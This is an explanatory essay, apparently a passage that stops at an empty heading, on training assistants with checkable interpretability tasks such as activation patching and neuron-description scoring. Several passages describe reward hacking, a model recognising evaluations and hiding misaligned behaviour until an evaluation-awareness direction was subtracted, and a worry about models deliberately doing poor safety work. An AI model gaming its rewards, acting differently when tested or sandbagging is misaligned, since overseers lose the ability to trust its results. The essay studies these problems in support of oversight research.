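# Checkable interpretability tasks as training signals for language model assistants

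## The proposal and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to pick the next token, and the billions of numbers inside it are unlabeled. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Most of its findings can't be checked automatically. For example, if a researcher reports that some part of a model represents honesty, a colleague can dispute the claim, but no program can verify it. For some other interpretability questions, anyone with access to the model can get the answer by running it. Since late 2025, researchers have trained language models on large numbers of these questions to make assistants that explain other models. Some of these researchers argue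 that an assistant that answers well must have understood the model it is explaining.

### One checkable question

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) have one language model, the assistant, predict how a change to the computation of the model under study, the target, will affect its answer. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" and is about to continue with "France". The researchers copy a vector of numbers from the target's run on "Rome is the capital of" and paste it over the vector in the same place in the Paris run. The assistant has to predict whether the target will still answer "France" and, if not, what it will answer. Running the target with the pasted vector shows whether the prediction was right.

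The copied vector is an *activation*, the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up often in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

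$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds one vector per token after layer $\ell$. The attention block, Attn, moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately and often supplies stored facts. Each block adds its output to the *residual stream*, a running vector that every later layer reads.

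This layout makes the Paris question harder than it looks, because the effect of pasting in the Rome vector depends on the layer. The target predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token, "of". If the researchers paste the Rome vector in at "Paris" in an early layer, later attention blocks can carry its contents to "of", and the answer may change to "Italy". After the last attention block, no information moves between tokens, so a paste at "Paris" has no effect on the answer. Somewhere between these points, the information needed for the answer has already reached "of", and where that happens depends on the model and the sentence.

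Li and colleagues divide the target's layers into four blocks and paste the averaged Rome vector into a whole block at once, so that the answer changes in enough cases. They also sample their data so that, for each combination of token position and block, about half the pastes change the answer. Otherwise, an assistant could do fairly well by following a rule of thumb about early and late layers.

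The swap is an example of *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation with one from a run on another input to see how the output changes. *Ablation* means removing a component, or part of the input, for the same purpose. Li and colleagues add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and have the assistant predict whether the target's answer depends on the hint. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats both patching and zero-ablation (setting an activation to zero) as interventions that fix an internal quantity $v$ at a chosen value, written $\mathrm{do}(v = v')$.

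Interventions show that a vector matters, but not what it represents. Features are more useful for this than single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that tends to be active on a recognisable kind of input, such as the names of cities. Its strength in an activation $h$ is roughly the dot product of $h$ and the feature's direction. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to separate these features by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary that Li and colleagues used has about 131,000 features for each layer, 32 for every dimension of the residual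 stream. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or play no causal role.

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Finding circuits by hand is slow, which is a large part of the appeal of training a language model to do it.

### Training against an automatic score

There are two standard ways to train a model on a question with a known answer. One is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on pairs of questions and correct answers. The penalty for each pair is $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$, which shrinks as the model gives the recorded answer a higher probability. Patching questions suit this method well because researchers can carry out the swaps, describe each result in words, and train the assistant to produce those descriptions.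 Li and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded answer. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is called a *verifiable reward* if the grader is a program that runs a check, with no human or learned preference judgment involved. Unit tests for code are a familiar example. In an interpretability version, the model might have to find a set of neurons whose removal stops some behaviour. Nobody knows the correct set in advance, but a program can remove the proposed neurons and check whether the behaviour stops. The attempts at a task must differ in quality, because if they all fail or all succeed, the scores don't show which kind of attempt to make more likely.

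AI laboratories pay a lot for tasks that a program can score. In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. They trace the demand to OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Their interviewees said a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and several said quality control at scale was the hard part of the business. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated settings in which models practise such tasks.

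Questions about a model's internals avoid much of this expense because the answers can be computed from the target model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report their own neuron activations and attention weights. One reason it gives for choosing these signals is that the task needs no outside labels and so scales across signal types, models and inputs.

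The people who build these tasks worry most about reward gaming, which they usually call reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the designers intended. For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the same repository. One interviewee's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". An interpretability assistant can also game its reward. If it is asked to predict what the target will say next and can see the prompt, it may guess from the text, as any competent language model could, and ignore the activations.

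### Steinhardt's proposal

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a research organisation, combined these ideas in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay of 18 December 2025. He proposes that researchers first find a task that an agent could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions or picking out neurons whose ablation switches a specified behaviour on or off. They then train an AI assistant on that task with as much data as possible. Steinhardt expects the assistant to become superhuman at the narrow job of understanding one particular model. Finally, the researchers have to extract what the assistant has learned, either by forcing its information through a narrow channel that people can read or by rewarding it for being explainable.

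"End-to-end" means that a single training signal shapes the whole assistant, from the raw activations it takes in to the answer it gives. The alternative at the time was to prompt an off-the-shelf model to form and test hypotheses about another model's neurons. Steinhardt's essay accompanied *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The paper objects that such prompted agents can be no better at interpretability than general-purpose models happen to be. Its own system learns to predict a target's behaviour from its activations through a short list of concepts. The paper also sketches assistants that the team had not yet trained. One would receive a description of a behaviour and ablate neurons to affect it, with a penalty for disturbing anything else. Another would patch part of an activation to transfer a named trait from one run to another, and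 would be rewarded if this succeeded.

Steinhardt concludes that sparse features are valuable because a person can inspect a short list of them, and that whether they match the model's own units of computation is secondary. Not everyone in the field would accept this. If he is right, researchers need not use lists. The narrow channel could carry propositional formulas, which would express how concepts combine, or the reward could include how well a person does at some task after reading the assistant's answers, with another language model standing in for the person to keep costs down. He also appeals to the "bitter lesson", a maxim in machine learning that general methods which can use more computing power eventually outperform hand-crafted ones.

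### The quarrel it was meant to settle

The essay was partly a reply to two others. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would now pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

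The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. It measured how closely an SAE with a given number of active features could reconstruct an activation. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from tests on concrete tasks. For example, it predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. SAEs did prove useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

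Nanda's favourite success is work at Anthropic that needed very little understanding. The company's model Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda still calls the ambitious programme one bet among several, but he thinks the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good elsewhere.

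Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of possibly misleading information. With a proper debugger, you can see all at once how many of your assumptions were wrong. He adds that future systems will differ from present ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

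Gao also denies that his programme lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from a written explanation, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics devised so far, but he points to progress on weaker ones. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left the MLPs unexplained. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison slightly favours the newer work, because his team trained special models to be easy to read.

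The main objection came from a commenter on Gao's essay, who argued that full understanding is out of reach if it means that a human can answer arbitrary questions about a model "without just delegating to some other system", because models contain too much detail for one person to hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant detail for each question doesn't help much, because one would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong.

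Steinhardt thinks both camps are half right. He credits the pragmatists with staying close to actual behaviour and data, but faults them for neglecting how much of what networks do is built from reusable parts. The ambitious camp sees that structure, but he finds its approach very indirect and possibly hopeless. In his scheme, the assistant has the ambitious understanding and people ask it pragmatic questions. This does address the problem of human capacity, but by delegating to another system, which the commenter ruled out. Much then depends on whether people have any way to audit the assistant.

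Steinhardt's position is closer to Nanda's than the labels suggest. Nanda accepts predictions about the outcomes of interventions as a good proxy task, and he lists teaching agents to do interpretability among the settings worth exploring. The important difference is that Nanda's team uses proxy tasks to find out whether a method works, whereas Steinhardt wants to train on them directly, with as much computing power as the assistant can make use of. Nanda warns that anyone who optimises too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks and miss the underlying problem, as with a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions. This risk is much greater when the proxy is a training objective than when it is an occasional test.

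### The argument from competence

Huang and colleagues argue, in two sentences near the end of their paper, that training on such tasks should produce understanding rather than a knack for the tasks. They say that interpretability tasks often have verifiable outcomes, and that an assistant that succeeds at one has necessarily learned something true about the target's internal structure, so "its competence implies understanding". This argument from competence has four premises when it is spelled out and joined to Steinhardt's last step.

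1. A program can check the answers to some interpretability tasks, automatically and in bulk.
2. Doing well on these tasks requires information about the target model's internals.
3. Having that information and using it is understanding the target model.
4. The assistant can pass this understanding on to people.

The first premise is the least controversial, and the Paris question is an example of it. The second includes the word "necessarily", but whether it holds is an empirical question for each task. Huang and colleagues present it as generally true, which seems hasty because an assistant might easily predict behaviour from the prompt alone.

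Whether the third premise holds depends partly on what one means by understanding. Suppose the assistant detects "Rome" in the pasted vector, recalls from its own training that Rome is the capital of Italy, and replies "Italy". It has used information from inside the target, but it may still know nothing about how the target gets from a city to a country. The two statements of the conclusion also differ in strength, and one could accept the weaker and doubt the stronger. The paper claims only that the assistant has learned something true. Steinhardt's essay says that the assistant has an incentive to acquire a complete understanding, which it "presumably" reaches in the limit of large data and large models.

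The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If the second is false for some task, a high score on that task is no evidence about the target's internals. If only the third is false, researchers may still have a fast and accurate way to predict what a model will do, which would probably satisfy Nanda, at least. The fourth matters most to anyone who wants people to oversee these systems. If it is false but the others are true, the assistant would understand the target but people would not, and researchers would have a second opaque network to explain.

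## What makes an interpretability task checkable

The argument from competence starts from the premise that programs can check the answers to some interpretability tasks automatically and in bulk. How much this gives us depends on what counts as a check, because researchers use quite different procedures for the purpose. In the broadest sense, a check is a function

$$C(M, q, a) = s$$

that takes the target model $M$, a question $q$ about it and the assistant's answer $a$, and returns a score $s$.

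Many checks first compute a reference answer and then compare the assistant's answer with it. For patching, Li and colleagues derive the reference from

$$T_{\text{patch}}(M, q) = d\big(M(x),\ M(x;\, h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x'))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the text that supplies the pasted activation, $\ell$ and $t$ are the layer and token, and $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Other checks don't need a reference, such as removing the neurons that an assistant named and seeing whether a behaviour stops.

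### Six standards of comparison

Checks differ mainly in what they compare the answer with, and this determines what a high score is worth.

| The check compares the answer with | A high score certifies that | It leaves open | Cost per example | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's observed output | the assistant predicted what the target does on this input | whether the assistant used the target's internals | one run of the target, or several if its outputs vary | sampling noise |
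| The observed result of an intervention | the assistant predicted the effect of this particular change | how the effect comes about, and whether it matters in normal use | two or three runs | the change may put the target in a state it never reaches by itself |
| A fact that researchers planted in the target | the assistant found something that is really there | whether it would find things that arose in ordinary training | little per question, but preparing the target may take a training run | the plant may fail, or may be unusually easy to spot |
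| The activation, rebuilt from the answer | the answer carries enough information to rebuild the vector | whether the answer's statements are true | a run of the model that does the rebuilding | the answer may work as a code and be false as a description |
| A label from another method or a publication | the assistant agrees with that source | whether the source was right | almost nothing once the label exists, though making it can take experts a long time | the source's own mistakes |
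| The opinion of a judge model | the judge approved of the answer | anything about the target that the judge can't see | one run of the judge | bias and inconsistency |

Output checks are the easiest to produce in bulk, since researchers can run the target on any text they like. Intervention checks take a little more work. The intervention can be an edit to the prompt or a change to the activations. Most research on training models to explain their own behaviour uses one kind of edit, in which researchers plant a known cue (such as a suggested answer to an exam question) and then remove it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests a wider range of edits and runs the target on each edited prompt, so every experiment yields a verified label.

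Passing an intervention check shows only that an assistant knows what a particular operation does to the target. The block-wide pastes that Li and colleagues use, for example, never happen when the target runs normally. An assistant that predicts their results may know much less about how the target usually gets from "Paris" to "France".

When researchers plant a fact, they know the answer because they arranged it. Huang and colleagues confirmed that their target model couldn't name the 9,950th prime number, then put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and tested whether an assistant could tell that the target had used it. Researchers can also compile a known program into a transformer's weights, which gives them a whole circuit to test against. In reconstruction checks, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the assistant's answer, and the score depends on how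 far the rebuilt vector is from the original.

### Observed facts and borrowed labels

The most important difference is between checks against a fact about the target model and checks against another method's account of it. If someone secretly swapped the target for a different model, output and intervention checks would give different results, because they run the model. A stored label would stay the same, and so would the verdict of a judge that reads only the answer.

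An assistant scored against reference descriptions loses points for a correct answer when the reference is wrong. Li and colleagues trained an assistant to describe features, using reference descriptions written by a language model and taken from Neuronpedia, a public database. A person then reviewed 100 of the assistant's descriptions that had scored zero. About 43% of these failures came from poor reference descriptions, and 11% came from the judge model that compared the two texts. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to characterise well, and only about 27% were plain errors by the assistant. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms to do with computation, but the assistant correctly described it as phrases that draw comparisons or contrasts.

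Training on such labels can still work, presumably because some of the mistakes cancel out over many examples. Li and colleagues also measured how well a second model could predict a feature's activity from its description. The assistant's descriptions scored 0.451, slightly higher than the 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels it had learned from.

Labels from published research are scarce and can be inaccurate. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found six circuit analyses with descriptions detailed enough to use. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tools to experiment on each circuit's components, and had another model compare its conclusions with the published ones. One earlier study had labelled an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token" head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most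 to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

Claude could also recite one famous circuit from memory, including each head's position and function, without running any experiments. Memory can't explain all of the agent's success, since its accuracy fell sharply once the researchers scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. But when an assistant may have already read the correct answer, giving that answer is poor evidence that it discovered anything.

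Huang and colleagues use a judge model for a clerical task, deciding whether a free-text answer mentions the hint they planted. The standard is still a fact about the target. When a judge instead rates how good an explanation seems, nothing ties its rating to the target. *Prospects for alignment automation interpretability case*, an essay on automating interpretability research, rules out judge models as training objectives altogether, on the grounds that optimisation would end up fitting the judge's biases. Clerical judges aren't perfectly objective either, as the 11% error share above shows, but the danger is much smaller when the judge has a fact to compare the answer with.

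Some labels fall between the two groups. Huang and colleagues also train on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. Nobody can observe an assumption directly, so the data set includes only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption. These labels are inferred from observed answers, and Huang and colleagues describe them as noisy.

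Observed facts can also go out of date. Training a model to explain its own behaviour may change that behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) computes its labels once, from a frozen copy of the initial model, so the reward is based on the initial model's behaviour even though the final evaluation is based on the trained model's. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) measures this gap by comparing the trained model's explanations with the behaviour of both versions.

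### What guessing can score

Even a check against an observed fact can give a high score to an assistant that knows nothing about the target. Suppose that 90% of patches leave the output unchanged. An assistant that always answers "unchanged" is right 90% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unchanged" answers that are right) and recall (the share of unchanged cases that the assistant finds):

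$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad F_1(\text{unchanged}) = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.947$$

The F1 score for "changed" is 0 because the assistant never finds such a case. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, is about 0.47. Li and colleagues report macro F1 for whether an output changed.

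In their hint experiment, Qwen3-8B had this habit before any training. It predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer. It correctly predicted the answer it would give without the hint in 96.4% of the cases where the hint made no difference, and in 10.3% of the cases where it did. Overall it scored 35%, because the hint mattered in about two thirds of the test cases. If the hint had mattered in only 10% of them, it would have scored about 88%.

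Researchers balance their training sets because a better metric doesn't fix imbalanced data. If 90% of cases are unchanged, an assistant can reach an average loss of about 0.33 by ignoring the question and always giving "unchanged" a probability of 0.9. On balanced data, the lowest average loss it can reach without looking at the question is about 0.69, so it has more to gain from learning about the target.

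A task needs a balance of changed and unchanged answers within each kind of patch, as well as in total, because some kinds nearly always change the answer and others rarely do. Li and colleagues aimed for an even split at each token position and block of layers, but the counts they publish for Llama-3.1-8B are even only overall. In the test data, patching the last token of the subject (such as "Paris") in the earliest block changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases. Patching the words "is the capital of", or their equivalent, in the last block changed it in 22 of 370.

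A simple rule could pick whichever answer was more common in the training data for a given kind of token and block. It would need the correct answer to the original question, but not the activation. On the published counts, this rule would be right about 75% of the time, with a macro F1 of about 0.74. The assistant trained to explain Llama's patches, itself a copy of Llama, scored 0.775. The comparison is rough, since the counts may not cover every kind of token, but much of the assistant's advantage over random guessing may have come from regularities like these.

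Balanced data has a drawback too, because test scores no longer show how well the assistant would do in ordinary use. If an assistant classifies 80% of changed cases and 80% of unchanged cases correctly, its "changed" answers are right 80% of the time on a balanced test. When only 10% of patches change the output, those answers are right about 31% of the time.

The natural baseline for scoring a written explanation is no explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trains the same scoring model with the explanation left blank, so any success it has must come from the test data.

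### Checkable, objective, faithful, important

A score computed by a program isn't necessarily objective, because the program may get it by asking a judge model for a rating. When Li and colleagues compared their judge's preferences with a person's on 100 pairs of descriptions, the two agreed exactly on 64. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the agreement to 81.25%, and they completely disagreed on only 3 pairs. Such scores also vary between runs. In one test in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scoring the same explanations again on identical inputs reproduced fewer than 10% of the token-level values exactly, although the two sets of values correlated at above 0.99. That much noise is harmless for an average, but the score still depends on which judge is used.

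A checkable answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes how the model produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on 40 reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. On 19 of them, the written reasoning had less causal influence on the answer after training. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not penalize reasoning that had little influence on it.

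*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards faithfulness more directly. The model earns a point if its explanation mentions an edit to the prompt exactly when that edit changed its decision:

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{mentioned} \iff \text{influential}\}$$

This penalises both leaving out a real influence and inventing a false one. But an explanation could still name the right influence and misdescribe how the model used it.

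A task can be checkable without being important. *Prospects for alignment automation interpretability case* looks for tasks whose answers are hard to predict from behaviour alone, easy to validate, and at least in principle quicker to reach with interpretability. It doesn't require the tasks to matter for safety, because their purpose is to reward good methods. For instance, one could ask which of several training examples would improve a model the most, and then check the answer by brute force. This seems reasonable for developing methods, but we may learn nothing we wanted to know from a high score on such a task.

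### Turning claims into predictions

A program can check the claim "the model will answer B" by running the model, because the claim is already a prediction. Researchers first have to turn a claim such as "Head 9.9 copies names" into predictions. This head is an attention head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small that helps to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the claim is right, then at the last word the head should attend to "Mary", and pasting in its output from a sentence with other names should push the model towards one of those names. Researchers also have to choose a threshold for passing. A program can establish that a head attends to the previous token 42% of the time, but researchers have to decide whether this is often enough to call it a previous-token head.

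If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Haklay and colleagues used this test to score how well heads are grouped, on a scale from −1 to 1. The groupings in published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random ones averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The test needs no expert labels, but it supports only the grouping, because two interchangeable heads could both have the wrong description.

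A more general approach is to give the explanation to a second model and measure how well it predicts the target's behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy would be a poor one, but an accurate statement of it would let people predict the model's refusals. The cost of scoring depends heavily on what the second model has to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a simpler prediction task and open-source models made scoring feature descriptions about 150 times cheaper.

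This approach has a weakness when the tests come from the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) derives hypotheses from each explanation and tests them on new situations. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may then face easier tests than one that describes a broader policy. Training an assistant on such a score could therefore reward it for saying less. The second model may also rely on its own priors about how models behave instead of on the explanation.

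"The model refused because it feared liability" is even harder to check. Huang and colleagues got roughly this answer from their assistant about half the time when they asked about refusals of harmful requests, and they concede that it is difficult to design an experiment that tests it directly. Researchers could suppress the features related to liability and count the refusals, but this would test the narrower claim that those features contribute to refusing.

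### How far the first premise holds

Programs can check predictions of a model's outputs and of the effects of interventions against observed facts, using a few runs per example. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay by a co-founder of Transluce, makes the stronger claim that most tasks in overseeing AI systems are "self-verifiable", because finding the answer takes a lot of work but confirming it is comparatively easy. It divides the questions into what happened, what could have happened and why it happened.

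The essay's claim is most convincing for questions about what could have happened. Finding a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware is hard, but once someone has found one, anyone can inspect the code. For questions about why something happened, the essay proposes varying the supposed cause to see whether the effect follows, and designing experiments that separate rival explanations. This works if researchers can vary the cause without changing much else, which they can't yet do with a fear of liability. The essay also counts answers as checkable if a judge model can verify them, but *Prospects for alignment automation interpretability case* excludes that kind of check. If we count only checks that don't rest on a judge's opinion, "most" seems too strong and "some" is safer.

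A commenter on the essay asked what happens when answers are hard to verify, such as whether a model is cheating too subtly for expert programmers to notice, or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. The author replied that such properties hopefully reduce to simpler concepts that researchers can verify one at a time, and that a good enough assistant could understand how these concepts combine. If so, the assistant would have to generalize from questions with checkable answers to questions without them, and researchers could not directly confirm that it had.

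## Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

The oldest automated check on the insides of language models has a second model predict the activity of one neuron or feature from a written description such as "city names". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes, gives some of the details.

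1. Run the target on many texts and keep those on which the neuron is most active. OpenAI's team ran 50,000 and kept the top 20.
2. Show these texts and the neuron's activations to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description and some new texts to another model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token from 0 to 10. It never sees the real activations.
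4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations over all tokens.

The result is the *simulator score*. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the prediction, and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the new text is "She left Tokyo for Paris" and the neuron's activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6.

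| Description | Predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| City names | 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 | $84/\sqrt{60.8 \times 120} \approx 0.98$ |
| Asian capitals | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | $52/\sqrt{60.8 \times 80} \approx 0.75$ |
| Proper nouns | 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 | $84/\sqrt{60.8 \times 120} \approx 0.98$ |

"Asian capitals" misses one of the two words that activate the neuron but still scores 0.75, because it correctly predicts the stronger activation and the three inactive words. "Proper nouns" is too broad, but it ties with the correct description, "city names", because every proper noun in the sentence is a city. If the researchers add "He thanked Maria for lunch", on which the neuron stays inactive, "city names" scores 0.99 over all ten words and "proper nouns" drops to 0.75. Whether the score can detect an overly broad description therefore depends on which texts the researchers include.

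### From GPT-2 to millions of features

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator to describe and score all 307,200 neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger target models.

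One likely reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. In one layer, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. This comparison favors the directions because the search adjusted each one to raise its score.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, replaced the prompted models with trained ones. They sampled many candidate descriptions of each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a candidate about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, while a list of word fragments including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. They then trained an explainer to produce high-scoring descriptions like the second, so the scores were already helping to train the model that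 writes the descriptions. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator, which made it affordable to score 25 candidates for each neuron. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $0.046 per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. With an untrained simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The expert, who was one of the authors, could revise each description after seeing its score but tried only about three per neuron, so some of the gap may come from the number of attempts. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. It could then give high scores to descriptions that people find less useful.

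Researchers have since applied the procedure widely to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, provided an open pipeline and cheaper tests. In *detection*, a model uses the description to identify which texts contain tokens that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

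Work from 2026 changes other steps. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows texts from the whole range of activation strengths to the explainer, and has the scorer predict how strongly each text activates the feature. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's description into separate meanings and revises them using real activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions from the feature's own representation. Li and colleagues train models to describe their own features and grade the descriptions with the simulator score.

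### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether descriptions that score at least 0.8 are accurate. They drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions with such scores. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the description, and recorded how often the neuron was active on those words (precision). They also collected words on which the neuron was active, and recorded how often these fit the description (recall). Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. For instance, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

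The descriptions carried some information, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. But the correlation between F1 and the original score was only −0.1. All 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect, so this figure is weaker evidence of a problem than the error rates are.

The precision is low because Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on five texts with very high activations and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if at least one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the test will miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time.

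In the second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. If some neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers built tasks like this around numbers, verbs, times and places. In each task they intervened on growing groups of neurons, starting with those whose relevant descriptions scored highest. This worked about as well as choosing neurons at random on most tasks, and modestly better on numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better.

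Neurons may be the wrong things to describe, however good the description, because Huang, Geiger and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. But choosing neurons by their activations succeeded, which shows that groups of neurons with the right effects existed and that the descriptions and their scores didn't identify them.

The descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. A simulator may interpret such a description differently from a person. The paper suggests using a programming language instead, which would remove the ambiguity but also much of the appeal of a plain description.

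### Good scores in untrained networks

A correct description may still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with randomized weights. Only some copies kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token). The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

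In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. A control that gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could distinguish some structure from none. But in small models the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

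This seems to happen because even a random network preserves information about its input word. The SAE can then find features that are active on a single word, which are easy to describe. In one network with random layers, a feature was active on "small" and the explainer called it "adjectives describing size". A description such as "the word *small*" would deserve its high score because it would be true, but it wouldn't describe a learned computation.

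Heap and colleagues do find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread grows in later layers of trained models but not of randomised ones, and some features in trained models are active on many different words and still fit their descriptions. They claim that good average scores can't establish that SAEs capture something learned, but not that SAEs fail to do so.

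### Scoring well without the description

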